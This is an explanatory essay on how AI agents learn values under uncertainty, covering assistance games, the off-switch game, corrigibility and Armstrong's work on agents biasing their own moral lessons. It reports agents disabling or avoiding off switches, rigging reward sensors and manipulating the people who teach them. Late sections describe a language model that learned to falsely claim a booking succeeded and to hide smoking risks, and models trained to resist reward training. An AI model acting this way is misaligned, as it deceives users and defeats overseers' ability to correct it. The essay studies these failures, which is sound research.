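The best policy is to ask. The benefit of asking is the difference between choosing after the answer and choosing before it:

value of asking = E[ value of the best action after the answer ] − value of the best action now

Here the value of asking is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. It can't be negative if asking is free, because the agent could ignore the answer. It is zero if no possible answer would change what the agent does.

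Abel and colleagues call this behaviour sensible, and it is better than killing three people without asking. But if the agent could not ask, it would kill them, as it would whenever it gave killing more than a 25 per cent chance of being right. It would also kill them if it asked and was told "death". A person given that answer would conclude that the companion was joking, mistaken or wicked, but the agent can't, because none of its hypotheses allows for the companion being wrong.

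A low prior probability that killing is right would not be enough to fix this. Even if the agent began with a probability of one in a million, a single answer in favour of killing from an infallible companion would raise it to 1. If the companion is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the same answer raises it only to about one in 10,000, and the agent bakes the cake. The agent then behaves well because its designer gave it a strong conviction that killing is wrong and some doubt about its companion, neither of which comes from solving the POMDP correctly.

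### The Burning Room

In the second problem, a person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether she cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7. A longer route avoids the fire, but the object has a 5 per cent chance of burning before the robot gets there. Asking which she values more costs 0.5. When there is a fire, Abel and colleagues give these values (ignoring the discount):

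| Policy | If she values the robot more | If she values the object more |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 |

They conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask. Their paper doesn't work out how this depends on the robot's probabilities, but we can calculate it from the table. If q is the probability that she values the object more, asking is worth 5.2 + 0.8q and the long route is worth 5.7, so asking is better than the long route only if q is above 0.625. At even odds, asking is worth 5.6, so the robot should take the long route without asking. If q is above about 0.97, it should go straight through the fire.

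The values in the table are also inconsistent with the paper's reward function. The table values the long route at 5.7, which is 0.95 times the reward of 6 for delivering the object that way, but this omits the penalty of 10 for losing the object. Including the penalty lowers the value to 5.2. Asking is then the best option from a q of about 0.385, so at even odds it is narrowly better than the long route, at 5.35 to 5.2.

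The two figures for the short route rest on different assumptions. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which assumes that a destroyed robot delivers nothing. The 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which assumes that the object arrives even if the robot is destroyed. If a destroyed robot never delivers, 6.5 becomes −0.5, the long route is better whatever she values, and there is no point in asking. If the object always arrives, −11 becomes −4, and asking is still best at even odds. So the case for asking her depends on whether a destroyed robot can still deliver the object, which is not an ethical question. This does not invalidate the general approach, but a designer who wants a robot to ask moral questions can't assume that the POMDP will make it do so.

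Abel and colleagues point out that their agent, because it takes into account the harm of gathering information, would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. This is true only if the agent already suspects that they are. Suppose an experiment does 1,000 points of harm if it is wrong and none if it isn't, and the agent values the knowledge at 5 points. The agent will go ahead if it thinks the probability that the experiment is wrong is below 0.5 per cent.

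### Learning with a partner

The companion in these problems only answers questions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human also acts, and may teach the robot through her actions. Researchers now usually call these games assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a set of possible goals θ, and a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on both players' actions. Only the human knows θ, and the two players look for the pair of policies with the highest expected discounted reward.

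If the human's policy is fixed, the robot's side of the game is a POMDP in which θ is hidden. The robot has a reason to help straight away with anything it is sure about, and to wait or ask about the rest.

A robot that ignores the human's teaching can be impossible to correct, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows with building blocks. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for shape A, while the side and the top are equally good for shape B. A robot that assumes the human chooses without considering what it will learn expects her to choose the side every time if the shape is A and half the time if it is B. If it initially gives A probability b, seeing her choose the side raises that probability to 2b / (1 + b).

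With b at 0.25, the posterior is only 0.4, so the robot still rates B as more likely, puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. No move available to her, including putting her own block on top, could have prevented this, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

A robot does better if it expects the human to teach it through her moves. If she wanted shape B, she would put her block on top, because that move rules out shape A. Choosing the side is therefore strong evidence that she wants A, even though both moves are equally good for building B. She doesn't have to say anything, but she does have to realise that the robot will interpret her moves this way.

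### Letting a person switch the machine off

The best-known application of this idea concerns shutdown. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then achieve the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

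If she is perfectly rational, she stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and its advantage over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 )

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. This is the value of asking again, with the human's decision as the answer.

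Suppose the robot wants to post a lost wallet to an address it found inside. It thinks this is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, because the guest may have moved. Posting the wallet at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If a reliable human can veto the plan, she blocks it in the bad cases, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should therefore wait, even though it thinks the plan is probably good.

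If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40 per cent this is 2, and the advantage is gone. More generally, if the robot is right with probability p and the stakes are equal, posting the wallet is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). When the plan looks better than doing nothing, the robot should wait only if

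e < 1 − p

An agent should wait for the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer the child an off switch.

They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, then

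Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly her approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions carry information. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows and as her decisions track the value of the action more closely.

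Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should not make robots as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants will be less useful. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. It is good with probability 0.99, but the designer has made the robot believe the probability is only 0.6. The robot therefore waits for the human to decide. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 8.9 on average, whereas acting would have been worth 9.8. They also found that the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

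### Does deference last?

In the wallet example, a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan will wait only for a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Even a perfect human's veto is then worth only 0.1, and the bother of consulting her could outweigh that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when humans have limited rationality, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

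This leads to an objection that critics call the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. If the robot can learn this by watching her, it will eventually have no reason to defer, and it may prefer to finish learning before it lets anyone switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the second possibility. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, but a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

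*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute as one between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The Center developed assistance games, and the Institute raised the objection. The paper's example is an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. This AI has a reason to consult people about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips, because it is uncertain only about the colour.

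One reply is that a robot that has learned what people want doesn't need to defer to them. If the car knows the way to the nursery and drives safely, nobody is worse off because the toddler can't stop it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues to support this. When people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally. The reply is correct provided that what the robot has become certain of is true.

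*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent that is unsure what a human values can still ignore her instructions if its reward is misprogrammed. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The robot doesn't know which value is correct, but the human does and can tell it what to do. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot scores the −50 as +54. This robot takes the risky action whatever she says. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it scores the risky action above shutting down in both cases. The harm from the faulty robots outweighs the benefit from the rest, so the average value is about −1 even with the best possible instructions.

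Building in a rule that the robot must shut down when told raises the average to 0.9. She orders the safe action, the nine sound robots obey, and she switches off the faulty one. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works, it will, and the average is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, the sound robots shut down too and no work gets done. If the reward exactly makes up for what the robot would lose by shutting down, the robot has no reason to avoid the switch or protect it, so it will go round the switch for even a trivial gain.

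Carey's numbers are invented, but his main point is hard to answer. People most want an off switch when something else has gone wrong, but the proof that the robot will respect it assumes that the robot's model is right.

Uncertainty gives a robot reason to defer only if the human's decision would reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't distinguish some sets of values from others, so even a well-designed robot would remain uncertain after any amount of observation. But this kind of doubt gives it no reason to defer. A woman with reversed values who reliably picks the worse option would press the switch in the same cases as a woman with ordinary values who reliably picks the better one, so the robot can't learn which she is from her pressing it. If anything, the possibility that she is anti-rational is a reason to trust her veto less.

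A robot does keep meeting new doubts that give it reason to defer, because people change their minds and know things that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's values could still choose a disastrous action because it didn't know a fact that the person knew. This is the better reply, and it suggests that deference need not disappear in ordinary life. It is less reassuring about very capable systems, which may know more of the relevant facts than the people supervising them.

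Another option is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent a small set of separate utilities, and claims that they guarantee the agent is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the paper's formal model, the switch works if the agent would actually be off after it waits and a human chooses "off". The guarantee applies within an adapted version of the off-switch game, so a designer would still have to implement the utilities without errors like the one in Carey's example.

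### When the machine knows more

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may have a reason to bypass the human it serves, even if she is perfectly rational.

In their example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete a person's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy type, written for version 1.0, or the modern type, written for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

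| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing which type of code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average. The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once, which is at worst a small mistake, and waiting only with modern code, which could crash her computer. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 on average and is the only optimal one.

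The natural remedy is to let the assistant tell her what it has seen. If it can tell her everything, she can make the decision herself, and the value in this example rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows all that it knows. But giving the human more information without giving her all of it, or allowing limited communication, can lead the assistant to defer less often, because the two can then divide the work better. Both players still do at least as well as before, so this is a problem only for someone who values the off switch for its own sake. Carey's example gives good reason to value it that way. Garber and colleagues also cite a result by Emmons and colleagues that an assistant can have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes.

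### How much of this can a machine compute?

A POMDP policy has to specify an action for every possible history of observations, and the number of histories grows quickly. With three actions, two possible observations after each and only ten steps, there are about 10⁴⁸⁸ policies. Abel and colleagues report earlier results showing that no algorithm can find the best policy in every POMDP without a time limit, and that with a time limit the problem is solvable in principle but intractable.

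In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) argues that this is typical. He examined problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that most are intractable in the general case, particularly if the agent has to find the best answer. He gives the example of choosing from a salad bar with 30 ingredients. If the taste of a salad depends on how its ingredients combine, there are more than a billion salads to consider, and someone who could imagine one a second would need about 34 years to be sure of choosing the best. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right, but people make decent salads without considering every combination, so the conclusion leaves open how good an imperfect machine could be.

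Laidlaw and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence on this question. Their assistance game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. It takes place in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A human player can see a plan of a house, and the assistant has to work out what she is building. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

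Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free method, failed because an assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most blocks wrong at first, so it mainly taught the assistant to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. Part of a neural network predicts the plan and the human's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does.

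| Assistant | Actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

The choice of simulated human also mattered. Models that assumed people choose roughly optimally predicted real players poorly and built much faster than they did. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions. Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

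This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure about a very large number of possible goals, but weaker evidence about ethics, because every goal was to build a house, the designers knew exactly how to score one, and a misplaced block is easy to remove. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to mislead the user, since the judge would score it against the real task. But the judge would then work like a written reward function, and the assistant could learn to exploit its mistakes.

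*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games, including the one with the blocks, in which a single move by the human can fully reveal her goal. A robot can solve these games exactly without planning through every possible future belief. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated games in which the human's preference may change from round to round. Over many rounds, the players earn at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, apart from a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. In the basic version, halving the bound on this shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP and NP, two classes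 of problem that computer scientists generally believe to be different, are the same.

The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a learning algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after every round. A robot that has posted a wallet may never find out whether that was right. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows moderately with the number of possible preferences, so the algorithm is still impractical when there are 10⁴⁰⁰ of them. Because the guarantee concerns total reward, it also allows some very bad rounds as long as the other rounds make up for them.

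## Can a learner bias its own moral lessons?

A robot that asks whether to return a wallet can often influence the answer by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and how to phrase the question. It could also influence the answer when it asks where the door is, but it has no reason to want a wrong answer, because it needs the right one to get through the door. A moral answer changes what the robot will try to do, so its existing values give it a reason to prefer some answers to others. The robot can't avoid this by starting without values, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn.

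Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, pointed out that such an agent could partly dictate its own future values by manipulating the evidence. It could do this without lying, by asking someone who is tired or choosing a convenient hypothetical case. An agent that wants permission to sacrifice one person for five could ask about the trolley switch, avoid mentioning the footbridge, and generalise from the answer. *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility* describes a world with a hundred people called Harry, who say that baking cakes is right, and one called Gertrude, who says that killing is right. If the agent finds killing easier than baking, it has a reason to seek out Gertrude's answer.

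### Two ways to avoid the answer

Armstrong's agent has a set of possible utility functions. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

Here w is a possible world, a whole course of events that includes any answers the agent hears. P(w | e, a) is the probability of that world, given the evidence so far and the action. u(w) is how good the world is according to utility function u, and P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is correct, given everything that happens in w. The agent therefore judges a world in which it hears "cake" by the value of cake, and a world in which it never asks by a mixture of cake and death.

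In Cake or Death, where the agent chooses between baking one cake and killing three people, the formula gives the same values as the POMDP if the agent expects each answer with probability 0.5. Asking is worth 2, and killing without asking is worth 1.5.

A small slip reverses this. Suppose the designer replaces P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), which doesn't depend on the answer. The agent still predicts correctly that it will bake after hearing "cake" and kill after hearing "death", but it judges both outcomes by its present, evenly divided values:

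- Asking: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1
- Not asking: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent doesn't ask because, by its present values, a future self that bakes one cake would be wasting the chance to kill three people. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem and warns that designers can easily make the mistake without noticing.

In the sophisticated version, the agent uses the original formula but has worked out that anyone it asks will say "cake". Even so, its values stay evenly divided until it hears the answer. Asking is worth 1, because the agent will then bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people.

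The bias can also favour the right answer. If the agent could either bake three cakes or kill one person, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 to hear someone say "cake". This isn't reassuring, since the agent wants that answer only because cakes are now easier.

### Conservation of expected ethics

Bayesian agents don't have this problem with facts. Suppose an agent is about to observe either o or its opposite. The average of the probabilities it will then give to a hypothesis h is

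P(h | o) P(o) + P(h | not o) P(not o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not o) = P(h)

If it knew that the observation would raise the probability of h, it should have raised it already. Armstrong requires the same for values. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[ P(C(u) | a) ] = P(C(u))

Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. In a comment on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), Ryan Carey noted that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had described roughly the same principle in 2008. The agent can still learn, since asking may move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, provided it considers both results equally likely. The sophisticated agent breaks the rule because it knows that asking would move the probability from 0.5 to 1.

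Statements that mix facts and values can avoid the rule. Suppose the agent knows it can produce three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. Without moral advice, it will produce whichever is easier, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable adviser would tell it, "The right option is the hard one." The agent would then produce one of the hard thing, worth only 1, so it avoids the adviser.

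Yet cake is equally likely to be the easy option or the hard one, so the expected probability that cake is right stays at 0.5 whether or not the agent asks. What changes is the connection between fact and value. If cakes turn out to be easy, an agent that never asked gives cake a probability of 0.5, while one that asked gives it 0. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact h:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

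The agent must now connect the right option with the hard one before it asks the adviser. It will produce one unit of the hard option whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the adviser.

Armstrong's 2016 post describes a more troubling example, in which a machine randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other. If both answers were equally likely before, they still are, so the simple rule permits the machine. The stronger rule excludes it if h can be a fact such as "these people would have said 'cake' if left alone". But Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger rule, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

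### An agent that doesn't mind

His alternative is to compensate the agent whenever its values change. When an instruction replaces utility function u with v, the agent's new score is

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The last term is meaningful only if the instruction can fail, so Armstrong sends it through a device that very occasionally blocks it.

Suppose the household robot expects 5 points from cleaning if its values stay the same, and 12 from returning lost property if they change. After the change, its expected score is 12 − 12 + 5 = 5. If it raised the value of the new job to 50, the formula would subtract 50 instead, and the score would still be 5. Armstrong proves that, if the utilities are bounded, the agent acts only on its old utility u before the change and only on its new utility v afterwards, and never gains by blocking or encouraging the change.

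The drawback, as Abel and colleagues observe, is that the agent has no motive to learn what is right. It won't avoid Harry, but it won't cross the room to ask him either. It will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. If throwing away a guest's wallet made the floor slightly cleaner today, the robot would do so even if it knew it would start caring about lost property tomorrow. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference. A designer could add a desire to learn, but this would upset the balance that made the agent indifferent.

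### Does a POMDP remove the problem?

Abel and colleagues think their POMDP, with its fixed objective, avoids both of Armstrong's failures. The correct utility function is a hidden fact that affects what the agent observes, so the agent can't predict a moral answer without also predicting what is right.

This works for the sophisticated case. If the person answering is always truthful, then

P(she says "cake") = P(cake is right)

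An agent that is certain she will say "cake" must already be certain that cake is right, so it can't consistently give cake even odds of being right. It therefore bakes the cake without asking. A commenter on *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* made a similar point, that confidently expecting a moral answer is already evidence about what is right.

But the argument holds only if the agent has a correct model of how answers arise. Suppose an engineer combines a program that predicts replies with a separate rule that treats every reply as truthful. The program predicts that a leading question will produce "death" 95 per cent of the time. Asking it is then worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9, compared with 2 for a neutral question, so the agent asks the leading one. In a true POMDP, the agent uses the same model to predict replies and to interpret them, so it would infer that the reply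 came mostly from the wording. If that model were wrong, the agent could still learn the wrong lesson without any incentive to, for example by taking a joke seriously.

The argument also holds only if there is a truth that the agent can't change. If "right" means whatever a person says when asked, the agent can make something right by getting her to say it. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* gives the example of a robot that saves energy if a human chooses home delivery. If her answer defines the goal, the robot will make her choose home delivery if it can. The discussion concludes that value learning is unbiased if the robot's actions don't causally affect the values.

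### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016) use two separate models in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function, not as the thing to maximise. A person who knows this function looks at the state s and sends a reward equal to the state's utility, but the agent can interfere with the sensor that receives the reward.

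An agent that treats reward as evidence about values can still bias what it learns. Suppose a chess-playing agent assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses. If the agent loses and sets its sensor to read 1, it will take the reading as conclusive evidence that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

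They add a constraint based on two probabilities: B(r | s), the probability that the agent's sensor will read r, and C(r | s), the probability of r implied by the agent's beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two match in every state that could result. Rigging the sensor to read 1 makes that reading certain, but the agent's beliefs about utility give it a probability of only 1/3, so the constraint forbids rigging the sensor. Losing with a working sensor has an expected value of (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

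The constraint also guarantees conservation of expected ethics. The average posterior for a utility function u is

Σ_r B(r | s) × C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

because B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel and the remaining probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to one. This is an elegant result, since the designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsified maximum reward, whereas the constrained agent acted on its beliefs about utility and, under most settings, could choose only states with a working sensor.

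However, the theory covers only one action followed by one reward, and the designer must find beliefs about utility that match the predicted rewards whenever the sensor works. Matching probabilities also doesn't guarantee that the sensor is accurate. If the two hypotheses about losing were equally likely, swapping +1 and −1 in the sensor would pass the test, although the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth from every reading. The agent would have no incentive to swap them, but the constraint would not prevent it from doing so by accident.

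### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong later developed a more general theory with three researchers at DeepMind. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a learning process is any rule that gives probabilities to reward functions after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning about a fixed environment μ:

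P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's actions affect what it discovers about the environment μ, but not which reward function is correct in each environment. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because fixed facts determine the reward function, so no policy can change the expected one. An unriggable process can still be influenceable.

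The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 by the banker's standard, and success as a doctor is worth only 1 by the doctor's.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
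| Parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact whichever one she asks. If they answer independently, they may disagree, and then her goal depends on whom she asks. No fixed fact could make "banker" correct if she asks her mother and "doctor" correct if she asks her father. But she can't make either career more likely by choosing whom to ask, because she doesn't know what they will say.

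In the riggable case she does know, so she asks her mother. She would do so even if it lost her 1 point by both standards, since 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 she would get by asking her father. Yet asking her father would then be better by each standard taken alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make this kind of sacrifice.

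Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it is equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

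The theory includes a partial converse, which is that given a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one. But the equivalent process may be very odd. For the parents who answer independently, in one version the correct reward when both recommend banking is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. I don't find this very reassuring, because nobody would have chosen to draw that lesson from two parents who agree.

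Armstrong and colleagues tested the example with Q-learning in a small grid. The agent lost 0.1 points with each step, the father stood nearer than the mother, and the agent could take money or a stethoscope without asking anyone. They stipulated that the mother's answer was correct, and compared an ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" one whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked.

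| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner did | Its own estimate of its reward | Its correct reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother before taking the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Took the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asked the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The agent whose parents would both have said "doctor" repeats the problem in the sophisticated version of Cake or Death. The counterfactual learner did better because its goal didn't depend on where it walked. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the reward itself. If its goal is to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change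 its goal.

A designer must still decide which counterfactual matters and define it precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct an agent after deployment.

### When the agent changes the person

Besides distorting what it learns about someone's values, an agent might change the values themselves. The person's later answers could then be sincere, and the agent could learn the new values accurately.

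Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting a person's reward function depend on a changeable state of mind. In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The system gets −100 the first time it shows him one and +100 each time after that, for a total of 100 over three steps. A system that maximises total reward, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at that time, therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

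Including Bob's state of mind in the hidden state of a POMDP would not settle what to do, because the designer would still have to decide which of his reward functions counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Which evaluation counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
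| The person's at the beginning | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person's values improve further |
| The person's at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they change | May permit little except inaction |
| The person's immediate evaluation only | Can still reward clickbait, and limits useful planning |
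| A reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to make the moral choice |
| All the person's possible evaluations, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | May permit nothing except inaction |

A system can still influence a person when it uses their original values. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is. The envelope in Armstrong's counterfactual has a similar limitation, because what someone would have wanted without the machine may be worse than what she would want after an honest conversation with it.

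Carroll and colleagues say that training on human comparisons roughly matches judging by the person's final evaluation, because people rate an answer after reading it. The system may therefore earn higher ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count as a person changes. Their optimism seems reasonable for ordinary help, but less so for a therapy chatbot or a tutor, because changing the person is part of its job.

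### Trained systems that influence their feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The model learned to influence the simulated users who rated it. In one task, an attempt to book a trip failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

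In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and were then likely to rate the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This resembles the problem with Bob, because the model gained by changing the person who supplied the rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

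When only 2 per cent of users in simulated therapy conversations were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to manipulate those users and behave appropriately with the others. It often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some cases, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

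These models were learning to get good ratings, not forming probabilities about what was right, so the experiments don't test Armstrong's agent directly. They do show that a system can learn to influence its feedback without anyone programming it to want a particular answer. More recently, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately trained to hold back could resist later reward training, and that leading models could reason about doing so when they had enough information about their situation. Because the researchers trained the resistance into the models, it remains uncertain whether ordinary training would produce a model that protects its values this way.

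## What evidence could decide between rival ethical theories?

Most of the agents described so far were unsure what somebody wanted. An agent can also be unsure what is right, regardless of what anyone wants. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do, she may be unsure how much she owes to distant strangers, and therefore whether she is obliged to give it away.

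Some philosophers think this kind of uncertainty makes no difference to what Alice ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. It holds that what she ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about the principles. Externalism may be correct, but it doesn't help an engineer, who has to build something without knowing which principles are true.

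### Adding up the theories

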